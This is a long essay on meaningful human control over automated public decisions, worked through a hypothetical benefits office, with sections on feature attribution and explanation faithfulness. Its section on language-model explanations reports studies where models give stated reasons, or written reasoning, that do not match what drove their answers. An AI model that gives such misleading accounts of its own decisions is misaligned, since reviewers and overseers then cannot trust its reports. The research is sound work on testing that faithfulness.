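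Neither condition requires anyone to look at each case. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that control can operate at a distance in space and time. It can also work through the surroundings, as when a city gives self-driving cars their own lanes because the cars can't yet deal safely with cyclists. The benefits office could similarly use the formula only for complete applications and give every file with a missing document to an official. Other researchers have since turned the two conditions into design properties, which matter most for how an office equips its reviewers.

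### Which reasons the system has to track

Veluwenkamp shows that the ambiguity of the word "reasons" has consequences. A motivating reason is the consideration someone acts on, made up of a belief and a desire. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. Someone who takes an umbrella because they wrongly believe it will rain has a motivating reason but no normative one.

Later work on tracking had mostly focused on motivating reasons. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio arranged the reasons behind a car's turn to the right on a scale from near to distant: the driver intends to leave the motorway, plans to get home, wants to sleep well, and hopes to perform well at work. Veluwenkamp objects that intentions and plans can be mistaken, and that the theory behind tracking was never about them. People acting under hypnosis or from addiction still act on their beliefs and desires, but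 they cannot respond to the facts that count against what they do. If guidance control means responding to good reasons, then tracking must also mean responding to good reasons.

Suppose the manager introduced the 15 points to save money. A formula that saves money tracks that motive, but it does not track the fact that an applicant meets the legal conditions for help. The same ambiguity can make an audit misleading. Auditors who recalculate the scores of their 100 sampled refusals will find no errors, since the software adds correctly. If they instead investigate whether those 100 people were entitled to help, they will find about 20 errors. On Veluwenkamp's reading, only the second audit provides evidence of control.

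The repair creates a new difficulty, which Veluwenkamp sets out. Defenders of the framework want tracking to help identify who is responsible, since on their view the people whose reasons the system follows are in control. But on some moral theories, all normative reasons are agent-neutral, meaning a reason for one person is equally a reason for everyone. Classical utilitarianism is the standard example. If it is true, the official, the manager and the contractor all have the same reasons, so asking whose reasons the system follows can't single anyone out.

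Veluwenkamp sees three options. The first is to reject agent-neutral theories, which is a large commitment for a design guideline. The second is to return to motivating reasons and give up the support of Fischer and Ravizza's theory. The third is to let tracing alone determine who is responsible, and use tracking only to judge whether the system responds to the right facts. Veluwenkamp prefers the third. It is also the most practical for an office, because auditors can check whether the system responds to the right facts, while responsibility can be handled separately through job descriptions and training.

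The repaired account, on which tracking means responding to normative reasons, has a drawback. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a commander who knowingly uses a weapon that can't comply with the law in order to gain an advantage. They say the weapon is under meaningful human control because it does what the commander wants, so such control doesn't guarantee good behaviour. On the repaired account, the weapon fails the tracking condition, even though nobody would doubt that the commander is in control and to blame. Tracking then starts to look more like a test of whether a system behaves well than a part of control.

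### Control for a purpose

The philosopher Jovana Davidovic objects that people ask who should exercise control and when before they have said what the control is for. She distinguishes five purposes, each of which leads to a different arrangement of control.

If the purpose is safety and accuracy, the human belongs wherever a human measurably reduces errors, which may be far from the individual case. If the purpose is responsibility, an organisation has more freedom in where it puts the person, provided that the assignment of responsibility is clear. If the purpose is to protect dignity, a human may have to make the final decision even when the machine is just as accurate. For democratic engagement and consent, the people a system affects need to understand it well enough to challenge it. For institutional stability, it may be enough that people see a human involved, because this makes them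 trust the institution.

This changes the question about the 90-second office from whether it is under control to what the 25 hours are supposed to achieve. If the aim is accuracy, the manager has to show that officials catch wrongful refusals without adding as many mistakes of their own. If the aim is to let applicants challenge the rule, the money would do more good in the audit office. A third possible aim is to reassure people with a signature. Davidovic leaves open whether reassurance is a good reason for human control, but in a public office it is a bad one when the reassurance is false, because applicants who believe that someone has examined their case may not bother to appeal.

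Purposes can conflict, and the approach doesn't rank them. Davidovic also allows that, for purposes of responsibility, even an arbitrary assignment of control might be enough if it is clear. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, argues that naming somebody arbitrarily does not satisfy the tracing condition, because that person needs the training and the practical means to act on their responsibility. They can both be right, because a clear assignment is enough to determine who pays compensation but not to justify moral blame. An owner, for example, may have to pay for damage without being at fault.

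### Several demands under one name

Scott Robbins goes further and analyses each word of the phrase. "Meaningful" may describe the human, who must then have the right qualifications, like a radiologist checking a scan. It may describe the control, which must then be more than a reflex. Or it may refer to the things that give meaning to people's lives, which should stay under human control. The "human" may be the designer, the operator, the person subject to the decision or the government. "Control" may apply to the data a system learns from, the inputs it receives, the outputs it can produce or the settings where people may use it.

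These demands can conflict. If the benefits office gives officials more freedom to depart from the formula, the officials gain control, but the council has less control over how the office spends its money, and applicants are less able to predict what will happen to them. A promise of "meaningful human control" is therefore unclear unless the office says whose control it means.

Robbins's *What machines shouldn't do* (2025) argues that attempts to secure control have fallen short because nobody first decided which outputs a machine should produce at all. It proposes that machines should not make evaluations, and gives four reasons: nobody can measure how well a machine evaluates, machines lack the moral agency that evaluation requires, they should not be in a position to change people's values, and they can't supply the considerations by which others would judge an evaluation.

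Much depends on what counts as evaluating. Deciding that someone's hardship is grave enough for help clearly counts, while counting documents clearly does not. The benefits formula lies between them. If a committee weighed the matter and chose 15 points, people made the evaluation and the software applies it. If the 15 points came from a learning procedure run on old cases, no person judged that a missing document should count so heavily, and the proposal would rule out the score in both offices, whatever happens to it afterwards.

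Two of the four reasons are weaker than they look. Where the law sets a standard, auditors can measure how often a system makes errors, which is how this office knows about its 200 cases. Current language models also readily produce considerations for their judgments, although those considerations may not have led to the output. The argument from moral agency doesn't depend on such technical limits, so it will matter most as systems improve.

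### The verdicts compared

| Account | 90-second office | Audit office |
|---|---|---|
| Operational control | Passes: the official can stop every refusal | Fails: refusals take effect before anyone can step in |
| Informed decision | Fails: the official lacks the facts that decide entitlement | Passes at most for the decision to adopt the formula |
| Tracking and tracing | Fails both: the process misses relevant reasons, and nobody combines understanding with responsibility | Can pass, if appeals and audits correct enough errors and one informed person answers for the system |
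| Tracking of normative reasons only | Fails | Can pass, if auditors check entitlement and not just arithmetic |
| Control for a purpose | Passes for reassurance; for accuracy, only if it reduces errors | Strong for public challenge; fails where a person must decide |
| Several demands | Gives the operator a nominal power over outputs | Gives the council and applicants some control, and no operator any |
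| No evaluative outputs | Acceptable only if people set the weights | The same |

Only the operational account clearly supports the 90-second office. The accounts that support the audit office do so only under demanding conditions. A sample of 100 refusals will contain about 20 of the 200 wrongful ones. The other 180 people depend on appeals, unless the auditors' findings lead the office to reopen old cases. If 36 of them appeal and win, the audit office pays 56 people and leaves 144 without their money. An official in the 90-second office who caught 57 wrongful refusals would do better for that year's applicants. No account of control can establish whether officials catch 5 wrongful refusals or 150, so someone has to measure how many they catch.

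### When nobody can step in

A system could satisfy the tracking condition while running entirely by itself. Many people see this as a refutation, because they don't see how a process can be under human control when no human can stop it.

Wood defends the possibility with examples from ordinary weapons. A soldier who throws a grenade can't call it back, but still controls its use by deciding where and when to throw it. Similarly, a commander who knows that an anti-tank weapon can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers can keep it away from building sites or limit how long it stays active. Wood distinguishes the "policy loop", in which people set the rules, from the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out, and locates meaningful control in the policy loop. He argues that a system that works within such limits extends its user's will.

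Wood thinks that tracking demands too much. A thermostat is under its owner's control although it doesn't respond to moral reasons. If a visiting colleague has an illness that makes a cold room dangerous and the owner forgets to change the setting, the owner has been careless, but the thermostat was never out of control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can reply that the system includes the people around the device, so a thermostat with an attentive owner does respond to the colleague's illness. But they would have to say that control was missing when the owner forgot, whereas Wood would say that the owner had control and used it badly. Wood's description fits better with blaming the owner.

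But setting limits in advance only helps with problems that someone foresaw. Wood assumes that users act in good faith and that systems don't go on learning while in use. Even then, an unforeseen case will eventually slip through, and how serious that is depends on whether anyone can undo the result. The audit office can pay a wrongly refused applicant a month later, with compensation for the delay, but a commander can't compensate a farmer who has been killed. The objection is therefore strong where harm is irreversible and there would have been time to intervene, and weak where mistakes come to light and the office can repair them.

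### When tracing finds a scapegoat

If an account of control requires only that every outcome be traceable to some human, organisations may simply appoint one. *The Decision No One Authored*, a self-published essay, argues that this kind of control can provide a person to whom others trace the outcome, even though that person never exercised judgment over the standards behind the decision. Someone may have every opportunity to intervene and still not have authored any part of what they accept.

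Kozlovski discusses a case that shows what is unfair about this. Herbert, a personnel manager, rejects an applicant named April on the recommendation of an accredited hiring system. The system is biased against Black women, though Herbert has good grounds to believe it isn't, and it gives no reasons for its recommendations. Kozlovski considers three senses in which Herbert might be responsible. He isn't accountable, meaning he doesn't deserve blame, because he couldn't have known that he was discriminating. He isn't answerable, because he can't explain why the system rejected April. And the discrimination isn't attributable to him, because it doesn't express his values and he only passed on the system's verdict.

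Defenders of tracing can reply that Herbert doesn't meet their condition either, since he doesn't understand what the system does. They intended tracing to ensure that somebody is able and motivated to prevent harm, and an organisation that picks a culprit afterwards has not provided such a person. This is a good reply to crude scapegoating, but it is less convincing against the essay's version, because a person can understand a system's capabilities and accept responsibility for it without having a say in its standards. The official in the 90-second office could memorise the formula in a minute and still have no power over the 15 points and no way of knowing that the document was in the wrong folder.

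A fair version of tracing therefore has to hold each person responsible for what they could change. The official is responsible for what they did with the facts on the screen, the manager for the 90 seconds, and whoever adopted the formula for the 15 points. Better explanations would help Herbert, but Kozlovski quotes Santoni de Sio's warning that explainable algorithms are neither sufficient nor necessary for closing responsibility gaps.

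### When people disagree about the relevant reasons

A system must track "the relevant reasons", and critics can fairly ask who decides which reasons are relevant. One council member thinks incomplete papers are a sign of fraud, and another thinks they are a sign of need. Each could declare the office under control or out of control by choosing which reasons count. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven admit that their condition has a moral element and that people who accept it may disagree about whether a given system satisfies it.

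They can reply that any standard for decisions about people has this feature, and that theirs at least makes the disagreement explicit. For a public benefit, there is also a procedure for settling the disagreement. The law defines hardship, the council can add detail, and courts can correct both. The reasons that count are then those of a self-governing public, and they don't include a contractor's hunch about missing documents. A private company that screens job applicants has no comparable authority behind its criteria, so the objection is stronger in its case.

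Kozlovski raises the difficulty that reasons sometimes fail to settle a choice, even when everyone agrees on the list. A person deciding between a career in law and one as a clarinettist may find that neither is better and that they aren't equally good either, so tossing a coin would be absurd. Suppose the benefits office has money for one more payment and must choose between a family behind on its rent and a man who can't afford to have his teeth treated. The software will rank them because its scores are numbers, and the ranking will hide the fact that the reasons didn't settle the choice.

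Philosophers have suggested two responses to such cases. One is to make the vague standard more precise by stipulation. The other, proposed by Ruth Chang, is to commit to an option and so create a new reason for choosing it. A public office should prefer stipulation, since a published rule treats the next family and the next patient alike. Commitment makes more sense for choices about one's own life, which is a good reason for software not to make those choices for people. Kozlovski makes a related point against tracking normative reasons alone. A gambler tells a self-driving car to take him to the casino, where he intends to gamble away his child's college fund. The decision is terrible, but should the car refuse to drive? When a system serves someone's own choices, their actual wishes carry a weight that a manager's wish to save money doesn't carry in decisions about applicants.

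### Matching the account to the decision

*Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) suggests scaling human authority to risk. AI may decide routine, low-risk matters alone, propose decisions under human supervision when the risk is moderate, and, when the risk is high, only support a human who makes the final decision. This is a sensible first approximation, but the time available also matters. Stopping a missile is a high-risk task that leaves no time for a human to make the final decision.

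When a mistake would be grave and irreversible and there is time to think, as in a decision to end a patient's treatment, the operational and informed-decision accounts should be used together. Someone must be able to stop the decision and know enough about the case to see when they should, because neither the power nor the knowledge can prevent a mistake without the other.

Tracking and tracing, with Veluwenkamp's repair, is the right account for high-volume decisions under settled rules, provided that the people affected can get mistakes reversed in time. It covers the whole arrangement of formula, audits and appeals, where most of the 200 errors arise and where an office can correct them. Decisions too fast for human review need the same account and limits set in advance, and the system making them needs a much better record of reliability before anyone depends on it.

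Robbins's proposal is the right place to begin when the standard itself requires judgment, as "grave hardship" does. People should decide what counts as grave before anyone automates the rest, and should keep deciding the cases that the agreed standard doesn't settle. But an office should answer Davidovic's question about purpose first, because it can't choose between these arrangements without knowing what its control is for.

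The benefits office needs different kinds of control for the different kinds of decision it makes. It can let the formula handle complete applications, with audits of entitlement, quick appeals and a head of service who answers for the results. Files with missing documents should go to an official with time to find out why the documents are missing, and the 15 points should go back to the council.

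## Explaining an AI output to the person who must decide

Suppose an official now has time to look into the file with 63 points. They can ring the applicant, compare the stated income with bank statements and search the office's post for the missing document. They may not need to know how the model arrived at 63.

### Whether control needs an explanation

In the Télécom Paris statement, Joshua Brand links explanation to justification, responsibility and control, and calls explainable AI "a necessary input to meaningful human control". An official who signs a refusal should be able to justify it, which takes more than reporting that the computer gave 63 points.

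An official does not always need an explanation of the model's output to justify a decision. If the bank statements show that the applicant earns too much to qualify, the official can justify the refusal without mentioning the model.

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, agrees that the purpose of explanation is control, and infers that explanations should go to the person using the system. A physician can evaluate a heat map laid over a brain scan, but a patient usually can't. However, Robbins argues that whether an explanation is needed depends on the decision, not on who or what makes it. A loan refusal requires an explanation whether a clerk or a program made the decision. A bank's fraud software can lock a card without giving reasons, because the customer can confirm the payment and all that matters is how often the software is right.

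An AI system's good track record doesn't explain the reasons for a particular output. Robbins notes that if the best heart surgeon in the world leaves a sponge in a patient, the surgeon's skill does not explain why the sponge should be there.

Robbins then argues that a reviewer can use an explanation only if they know which considerations are acceptable for the decision. But if people already know that, they can write the considerations into ordinary rules and do not need machine learning. Robbins concludes that offices should not use machine learning for any decision that requires an explanation.

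The catch does not always hold, because people can often recognise a bad reason without being able to list all the good ones in advance. They may also know that income should count without knowing how much, and a learning procedure can estimate that from past cases. Robbins's conclusion is convincing where the weight is a judgment about what applicants deserve, as with the 15 points for a missing document.

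Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, agrees that someone must be able to explain the final decision, but finds other uses for opaque systems. One health insurer's software pays claims that score above a threshold and passes the rest to employees, who assess them without AI. A system for suspected sepsis proposes hypotheses and further tests instead of a diagnosis, so doctors can use the test results to explain their diagnosis. In both cases a person can give full reasons for the decision even though nobody can explain the software.

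The benefits office could copy the insurer. The model would approve the 9,000 applications that score below 60, and officials would receive the other 1,000 without a score or a recommendation. They would have to review all 1,000 in full each year. They would still not be entirely independent of the model, since they would soon guess that any file they received had something wrong with it.

So control over a case requires an explanation of the output only to the extent that the official relies on it. Most officials who see a 63 will rely on it to some degree, so they need to know what it consists of. Brand's later work gives a different reason for explaining. *Does Explainable AI Have Moral Value?* (Brand and Nannini, 2023) bases explanation on moral duties and reciprocity. Brand argues in a doctoral thesis, summarised in Télécom Paris' *PhD defense Joshua Brand* (2026), that explanation sustains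 the relations of duty and right on which even accuracy and efficiency depend. On that view, the office may owe people an explanation even when no reviewer needs one to stay in control.

### Models that a reviewer can read

The simplest way to explain a model is to use one that people can read. *When is Explainable AI Useful?* (Robbins, 2025) gives the example of a decision tree for loans. The tree approves anyone who earns more than 5,000 euros a month, or more than 3,000 with no debt, and rejects everyone else. A reviewer can explain any result by following the branches. The benefits formula is just as readable. In both cases the model itself is the explanation, so the explanation can't be inaccurate.

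Buijsman cites several studies that found no clear trade-off between explainability and accuracy. But Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, found a large one when they compared models on a public set of 32,581 credit applications. Among 6,517 test cases, their most accurate system, which combined five models, wrongly flagged 40 borrowers who had repaid their loans and missed 364 who had not. Logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs much as the benefits formula does, wrongly flagged 570 and missed 473. A lender who insisted on that readable model might turn away 530 more people who would have repaid.

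The same comparison shows that extra complexity can bring very little benefit. The five-model system identified only six more defaults than a random forest, a standard method that averages many decision trees.

### Dividing a score among its inputs

When nobody can interpret the model directly, an office can use feature attribution, which assigns each input a share of the model's output. The best-known method uses the Shapley value, which game theorists devised to divide a group's winnings among its members. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) adapted it to machine learning under the name SHAP, which treats the inputs as the members and the model's output as the winnings.

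Imagine that someone reveals the applicant's details one at a time. Before they reveal anything, the best guess at the score is the average over all applicants. Each new detail changes the guess. The Shapley value of an input is the average change it causes, taken over every order in which someone could reveal the details. In symbols:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

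φᵢ is the share of input i, and n is the number of inputs. S is a set of inputs already revealed, not including i, |S| is the number of inputs in it, and v(S) is the expected score when only those inputs are known. The sum runs over every possible S, and the fraction with the factorials is the proportion of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

At the benefits office, applicants earn 900 euros a month on average and are missing 0.4 documents on average. The average score is therefore 0.04 × 900 + 15 × 0.4 = 42. For the applicant with 1,200 euros and one missing document, there are four values of v:

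| Details revealed | Expected score |
|---|---|
| None | 36 + 6 = 42 |
| Income only | 48 + 6 = 54 |
| Missing document only | 36 + 15 = 51 |
| Both | 48 + 15 = 63 |

Two inputs can be added in two orders, and each order counts for half. Income raises the expected score from 42 to 54 if it comes first and from 51 to 63 if it comes second, so its share is ½ × 12 + ½ × 12 = 12. The document's share is ½ × 9 + ½ × 9 = 9. The explanation therefore divides the score of 63 into 42 points for an average applicant, 12 for this applicant's income and 9 for the missing document.

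The order makes no difference here because the formula only adds. A shortcut for such models is to multiply each weight by the difference between the applicant's value and the average: 0.04 × (1,200 − 900) = 12 and 15 × (1 − 0.4) = 9. If a missing document counted double for people on high incomes, the order would matter and the averaging would be needed.

Lundberg and Lee prove that, among explanations that add up contributions in this way, only the Shapley value has all three of the following properties. The contributions add up to the output. An absent input has a contribution of zero. If someone changes the model so that an input adds at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, that input's contribution doesn't fall.

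These properties do not prevent misreading. An official could easily take "9 points for the missing document" to mean that supplying the document would lower the score by 9. It would lower it by 15, because the 9 is measured relative to the average applicant, who is missing 0.4 documents. An applicant with 1,350 euros and one missing document scores 69. Subtracting 9 gives 60, at which the model would still recommend refusal, but with the document in the file the score is actually 54 and the model recommends payment.

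The choice of comparison can change which input looks most important. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) points out that multiplying weights by values implicitly compares each input with zero. With zero as the comparison, income accounts for 48 of the 63 points and the document for 15. Compared with an applicant who earns 1,100 euros and has complete papers, income accounts for 4 points and the document for 15. All these figures are correct, but an official needs to know which comparison is on the screen.

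### Why attribution methods disagree

Two programs can calculate Shapley values for the same applicant and the same formula and still produce different numbers. The calculation above assumed that the office can't infer anything about someone's documents from their income. Suppose instead that, on average, people with one missing document earn 700 euros and people who earn 1,200 euros are missing 0.2 documents. If the software takes this into account, the expected score is 51 based only on the income and 43 based only on the document. The shares become 14.5 for income and 6.5 for the document.

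LIME, the main alternative to SHAP, makes many slightly altered copies of a case, runs the model on them and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, giving the closest copies the most influence. SHAP software usually has to estimate its values too, because the number of sets of inputs to consider grows quickly, from four with two inputs to 131,072 with the 17 inputs in Pratama and Tseng's system.

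Pratama and Tseng found that SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important inputs but ordered them differently, with a rank correlation of 0.43. LIME's top input ranked eleventh under SHAP. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports an earlier comparison of six methods in which the median rank correlations were below 0.5. It argues that much of this disagreement is expected because the methods calculate different quantities. Anyone calling a method unstable should first check that both methods explain the same output, use the same comparison and treat unknown inputs the same way.

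The same explanation method, with the same settings, can give different explanations for two models that make the same predictions. Thackshanaramana (2026) made 93,510 comparisons between such models on 24 datasets in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*. In 35.4% of them, the rank correlation between the models' SHAP attributions was below 0.5. Attributions mostly agreed between models of the same type but often differed between tree-based and linear models. In one example, both models rated a defendant as high-risk, but one relied mainly on prior convictions and the other mainly on age.

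The explanations may still be correct, since the two models may reach the same result by different routes. But an attribution describes a model, not the world. In Pratama and Tseng's system, a previous default ranked sixteenth of 17 inputs, although previous defaults clearly matter to the lender. They affected the borrower's credit grade, which the model used. A reviewer who read the attribution as a list of causes would conclude that the default hardly counted.

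Disagreement between explanation methods is most useful to a reviewer as a warning. *XALIGN* (2026), which compared three methods on German credit data and other examples, treats agreement as a sign that an explanation is robust and disagreement as a reason to investigate before acting. Agreement is weaker evidence than *XALIGN* suggests, because methods that share an assumption can also share the errors it causes.

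### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

A faithful explanation describes what actually produced the output. The usual test is to change something and see whether the output changes as the explanation implies. For example, if an explanation gives great weight to an input, removing that input should change the output.

In the "remove and retrain" test (Hooker and colleagues, 2019), researchers delete the inputs that an explanation method ranks as most important, train a new model on what is left and measure how far accuracy falls. They retrain because the original model never learned to handle missing inputs, so its errors might come from the gaps rather than from the loss of important information. If the method has found the inputs that matter, accuracy should fall further than it does when inputs are deleted at random. According to *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model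 Method Pair* (2026), many popular methods did no better than random.

Another test is to replace the numbers the model has learned with random ones and run the explanation method again. If the explanation barely changes, it can't have depended on what the model learned. Adebayo and colleagues introduced this test in 2018 and found that some popular methods for explaining image classifiers failed it. The benefits office could run an equivalent test by changing the 15 in the formula to 0. The document's share should then fall from 9 to 0. If the program still displayed 9, it would not be explaining the formula.

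Robbins doubts that anyone can check these explanations. *When is Explainable AI Useful?* compares them to translations from a language nobody else can read. It also compares them to outsiders' explanations of a hiring committee's choice, based only on the applications and the result. On this view, explanation software only adds a second opaque process to the first.

But one can test a translation without knowing the language. If a phrase supposedly means "turn left", one can say it to drivers and watch what they do. Removal tests work the same way. They can refute an explanation, and if it passes repeatedly, there is some reason to rely on it for similar cases. They can't rule out Robbins's main worry, that the model uses a combination of inputs that people have no word for.

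Robbins makes a better point about outputs that people can check directly. If a biopsy will settle whether a mole is cancerous, the doctor gains little from knowing which edge pattern the software detected. Similarly, an official can check whether the office received a document by looking in the file. The explanation is still useful to the official because it identifies which document to look for.

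### Past cases and confidence scores

The office could show the official a few earlier applicants with similar incomes and one missing document, along with what happened to their claims, instead of breaking the score down by factor. Caseworkers already compare cases this way, and an earlier case might remind the official that documents often end up in the wrong folder.

Such a list depends on what the software counts as similar, and with only two inputs it can't match applicants by illness or rent. It can also repeat old mistakes. If the office refused five similar people without looking into their cases, and none of them appealed, the five refusals will look like confirmation. The list also doesn't explain the 63, since the formula doesn't compare applicants. It's better to treat the list as additional evidence.

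A confidence score estimates how likely the output is to be right. The 63 is not a confidence score, although officials may read it as one. Since 800 of the 1,000 recommended refusals are correct, the office could truthfully print "80% reliable" beside each one, but this would hide the differences between cases. Suppose 250 of the refusals score just over the threshold and 100 of those are wrong, while another 100 are wrong among the remaining 750. Then the model is right 60% of the time in the first group and about 87% in the second. An official with limited time would want to know which group a file belongs to.

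A confidence score is calibrated if, for example, outputs marked 80% are right 80% of the time. Pratama and Tseng's system ranked borrowers well, but its calibration error was 0.117, more than twice the 0.05 they had set as acceptable. The system's probabilities also determined whether a loan officer saw "high", "moderate" or "low" risk. Offices can often correct this error with little effort by adjusting the probabilities on data they have set aside, which Pratama and Tseng had not done.

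People also respond only weakly to a general statement about a system's accuracy. Buijsman recounts an experiment by Yin and colleagues (2019) in which people told that a system was 95% accurate agreed with it 81% of the time, while those told it was 60% accurate still agreed 75% of the time.

### Reasons written by a language model

Few officials want to read a column of attribution scores, so developers increasingly use a language model to turn the scores into prose. Pratama and Tseng built such a system and closely checked one of its explanations, which concerned a 34-year-old loan applicant who earned $92,000 and wanted to borrow $92,000 for a business venture. The scoring system put the risk of default at 94%, mainly because of the size of the loan.

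The written explanation listed age, income and the venture as factors that raised the risk, but according to the attributions, all three lowered it. It also omitted the size of the loan, which contributed nearly three times as much as the next factor. Because the explanation was fluent and reached the right overall verdict, a busy loan officer would probably have accepted it. This was a single case with a small language model of 2.7 billion parameters, so it can't establish a failure rate. But it shows that careful instructions are not enough, because the prompt contained the correct figures for the main factors.

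Explanations are harder to check when the language model has made the recommendation itself, because there may be no list of attributions to compare them with. Researchers therefore test whether the stated reasons match the model's behaviour. In a simple test described in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), a model judges a story in which Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report. The researchers then change the story so that Jordan "secretly" stays late. If the judgment changes, a faithful explanation should mention the secrecy.

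Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model answered a question, for example whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. Five other models then predicted what it would answer about a similar patient, first without the explanation and then with it. The researchers used 7,000 such pairs, mostly from real data on health, employment and income, and measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

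gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions were right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the gain would be 30%, because the explanation would have eliminated 6 of the 20 percentage points of error. The measured gains ranged from 11% to 37%. The models' own explanations also helped more than explanations written by other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. This suggests that models have some access to their own decision criteria that outsiders lack.

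But between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the next answer wrong. GPT-5.2, for instance, had to choose between driving straight on and killing four men, and swerving and killing four women. It drove on, citing a principle against taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved and killed the men. In the income data, changes in education or occupation made misleading explanations more likely, but changes in sex, race or age did not. Mayne and colleagues conclude that most of the failures came from difficulty describing the main criteria rather than from hiding bias.

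Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, found weaker evidence in smaller open models. The candidates were films and other encyclopedia entries, each with a short profile. A model chose one and named a fact that a rejected profile lacked. Rastogi added a sentence supplying that fact to the rejected profile and asked again, then repeated the test with an irrelevant sentence of similar length.

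The experiment compared adding the fact that a model had called missing with adding an irrelevant sentence. In one group of three models, when only one of these additions switched the choice to the rejected profile, it was the missing fact about 3.6 times as often as the irrelevant sentence. The effect was not statistically significant in a second group of models, or when the first group had six options instead of four. Adding an irrelevant sentence to the profile that the model had criticised also changed more choices than adding it elsewhere, so part of the effect may be unrelated to the stated reason. In about 32% of specific complaints, the profile already contained the fact that the model called missing.

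Larger models may be better at explaining what would change their answers. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to state a change to the input that would reverse their answer, then tested that change. Each doubling in model size was associated with a 12 percentage point increase in the success rate. Mayne and colleagues saw a similar trend in some open model families but none among the commercial models, so an office that buys a larger model may not solve the problem.

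Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that these models were generally more faithful than others but still sometimes gave reasoning that didn't match what drove the answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews ways to test whether written reasoning is faithful, such as cutting it short or inserting a mistake and checking whether the answer changes. If the answer stays the same, it probably didn't depend on the written steps.

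*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that these tests work poorly on language models. The same model can give different answers and explanations to the same question, so a changed answer may be due to chance. This is a good reason to distrust a single result, but the tests are still worth running. Repeating each test helps, and Rastogi removed the problem by using settings that always produced the same answer.

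The studies support using a model's stated reasons as leads to follow up, but not signing a refusal based on them. If the rate Mayne and colleagues found for the leading models held here, roughly 60 to 90 of the office's 1,000 refusals would come with a misleading explanation.

### What the reviewer should see

For the applicant with 63 points, the official's screen could show:

- the calculation behind the 63, and the threshold of 60
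- the name of the missing document, the date the office asked for it, and a list of everything the applicant has sent
- a note that the formula ignores rent, debts and illness
- how often recommended refusals with similar scores have turned out to be wrong.

The second item is the most valuable because only it could reveal that the office lost the document. The list leaves out Shapley values because this formula is simple enough to show directly. An office with an opaque model would need them, along with a plain description of the comparison ("compared with the average applicant") and a warning where methods disagree about whether an input raised or lowered the score. Only a trial with reviewers can establish whether such a screen leads to better decisions.

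If the office wants sentences instead of figures, a fixed template is safer than free text for a formula this simple. For text from a language model, Pratama and Tseng propose three automatic checks: the text must mention only factors the model received, give each factor's direction correctly, and include the largest factor. The official should never see text that fails a check, and can be shown a template instead. These checks would have stopped the explanation that left out the size of the loan.

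An official can spot some misleading explanations without tools. The explanation may list a document as missing when it's in the file, include a fact that appears nowhere in the application, or give contributions that don't add up to the score. A vague reason such as "overall risk profile" is also a warning sign, because nothing in the file could contradict it.

Officials can detect other failures only by comparing cases. An explanation that cites incomplete documents looks reasonable until someone finds that the model recommended paying another applicant with a similar income and the same document missing. The office therefore needs to let officials look up comparable files and rerun the model with one detail changed. If the official scans in the missing document and the score stays at 63, either the explanation is wrong or the software hasn't registered the document, and the refusal should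 not go out in either case.

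## Giving the human reviewer the power, time and information to decide

Even a well-designed screen is of little use to an official who has 90 seconds for each file, or whose manager treats every override as a mistake. Before the first case arrives, the office has to decide how much time officials will get and how managers will treat overrides. It should begin by working out what its account of meaningful human control requires of each person involved.

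### Turning control into requirements

*Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) turns the conditions of tracking and tracing into four properties that designers can build into a system.

The first property is an explicit "moral operational design domain". Carmakers already specify the roads and weather in which an automated driving system can work, and a human driver is responsible outside those conditions. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add moral limits to these technical ones. A person can use a hammer as a weapon but ought not to. The office can likewise use the benefits formula to score someone who fled home without their papers, but it ought not to, because the missing papers are not evidence against that person's need. The office should therefore write down which applications the formula may score and send the others to an official without a score.

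Second, the people and the software need appropriate and compatible representations, so that they don't represent the same case in conflicting ways. In the benefits software, "missing" means that no scan is attached to the file, but an official may take it to mean that the applicant never sent the document. The label "no scan found" would prevent that misunderstanding.

Third, a person's responsibility must match their ability and authority to control the system, as a fair version of tracing also requires. If the manager wants officials to answer for wrongful refusals, the officials need enough time to find them.

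Finally, the software's actions must be explicitly linked to the actions of people who know they are responsible. The office's records could show which official decided each refusal and who approved each change in the formula.

The researchers, who included engineers, philosophers and designers, brainstormed these properties from the theory and illustrated them with scenarios about self-driving cars and software that scores job interviews. The properties are sensible design goals, but this work doesn't show that an office with all four makes fewer mistakes.

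Someone also has to be responsible for meeting each requirement. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, arranges the people who influence a system by how close they are to its operation. The driver of an automated car is close, while its designers and regulators are further away and control it by changing its design or the rules. Calvert finds it striking that an earlier framework for weapons included only the operator. The benefits office would make the same mistake if it wrote every duty into the official's job description, because the manager sets the minutes per file, the contractor builds the screen and the council makes the rules.

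Calvert also describes a proposal by Amoroso and Tamburrini to set out the requirements for human control over weapons as if-then rules. The "if" part describes the task and its setting, and the "then" part specifies what a human must do. The benefits office could adopt rules such as "if a document is missing, an official decides before any letter goes out".

### The Dutch guidance

A framework for every autonomous technology is too general to specify what an official should see or how long a file should take. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, has published more practical guidance. It released a consultation draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), in March and the final version on 23 July. Both cover four areas: the human, technology and design, process, and governance.

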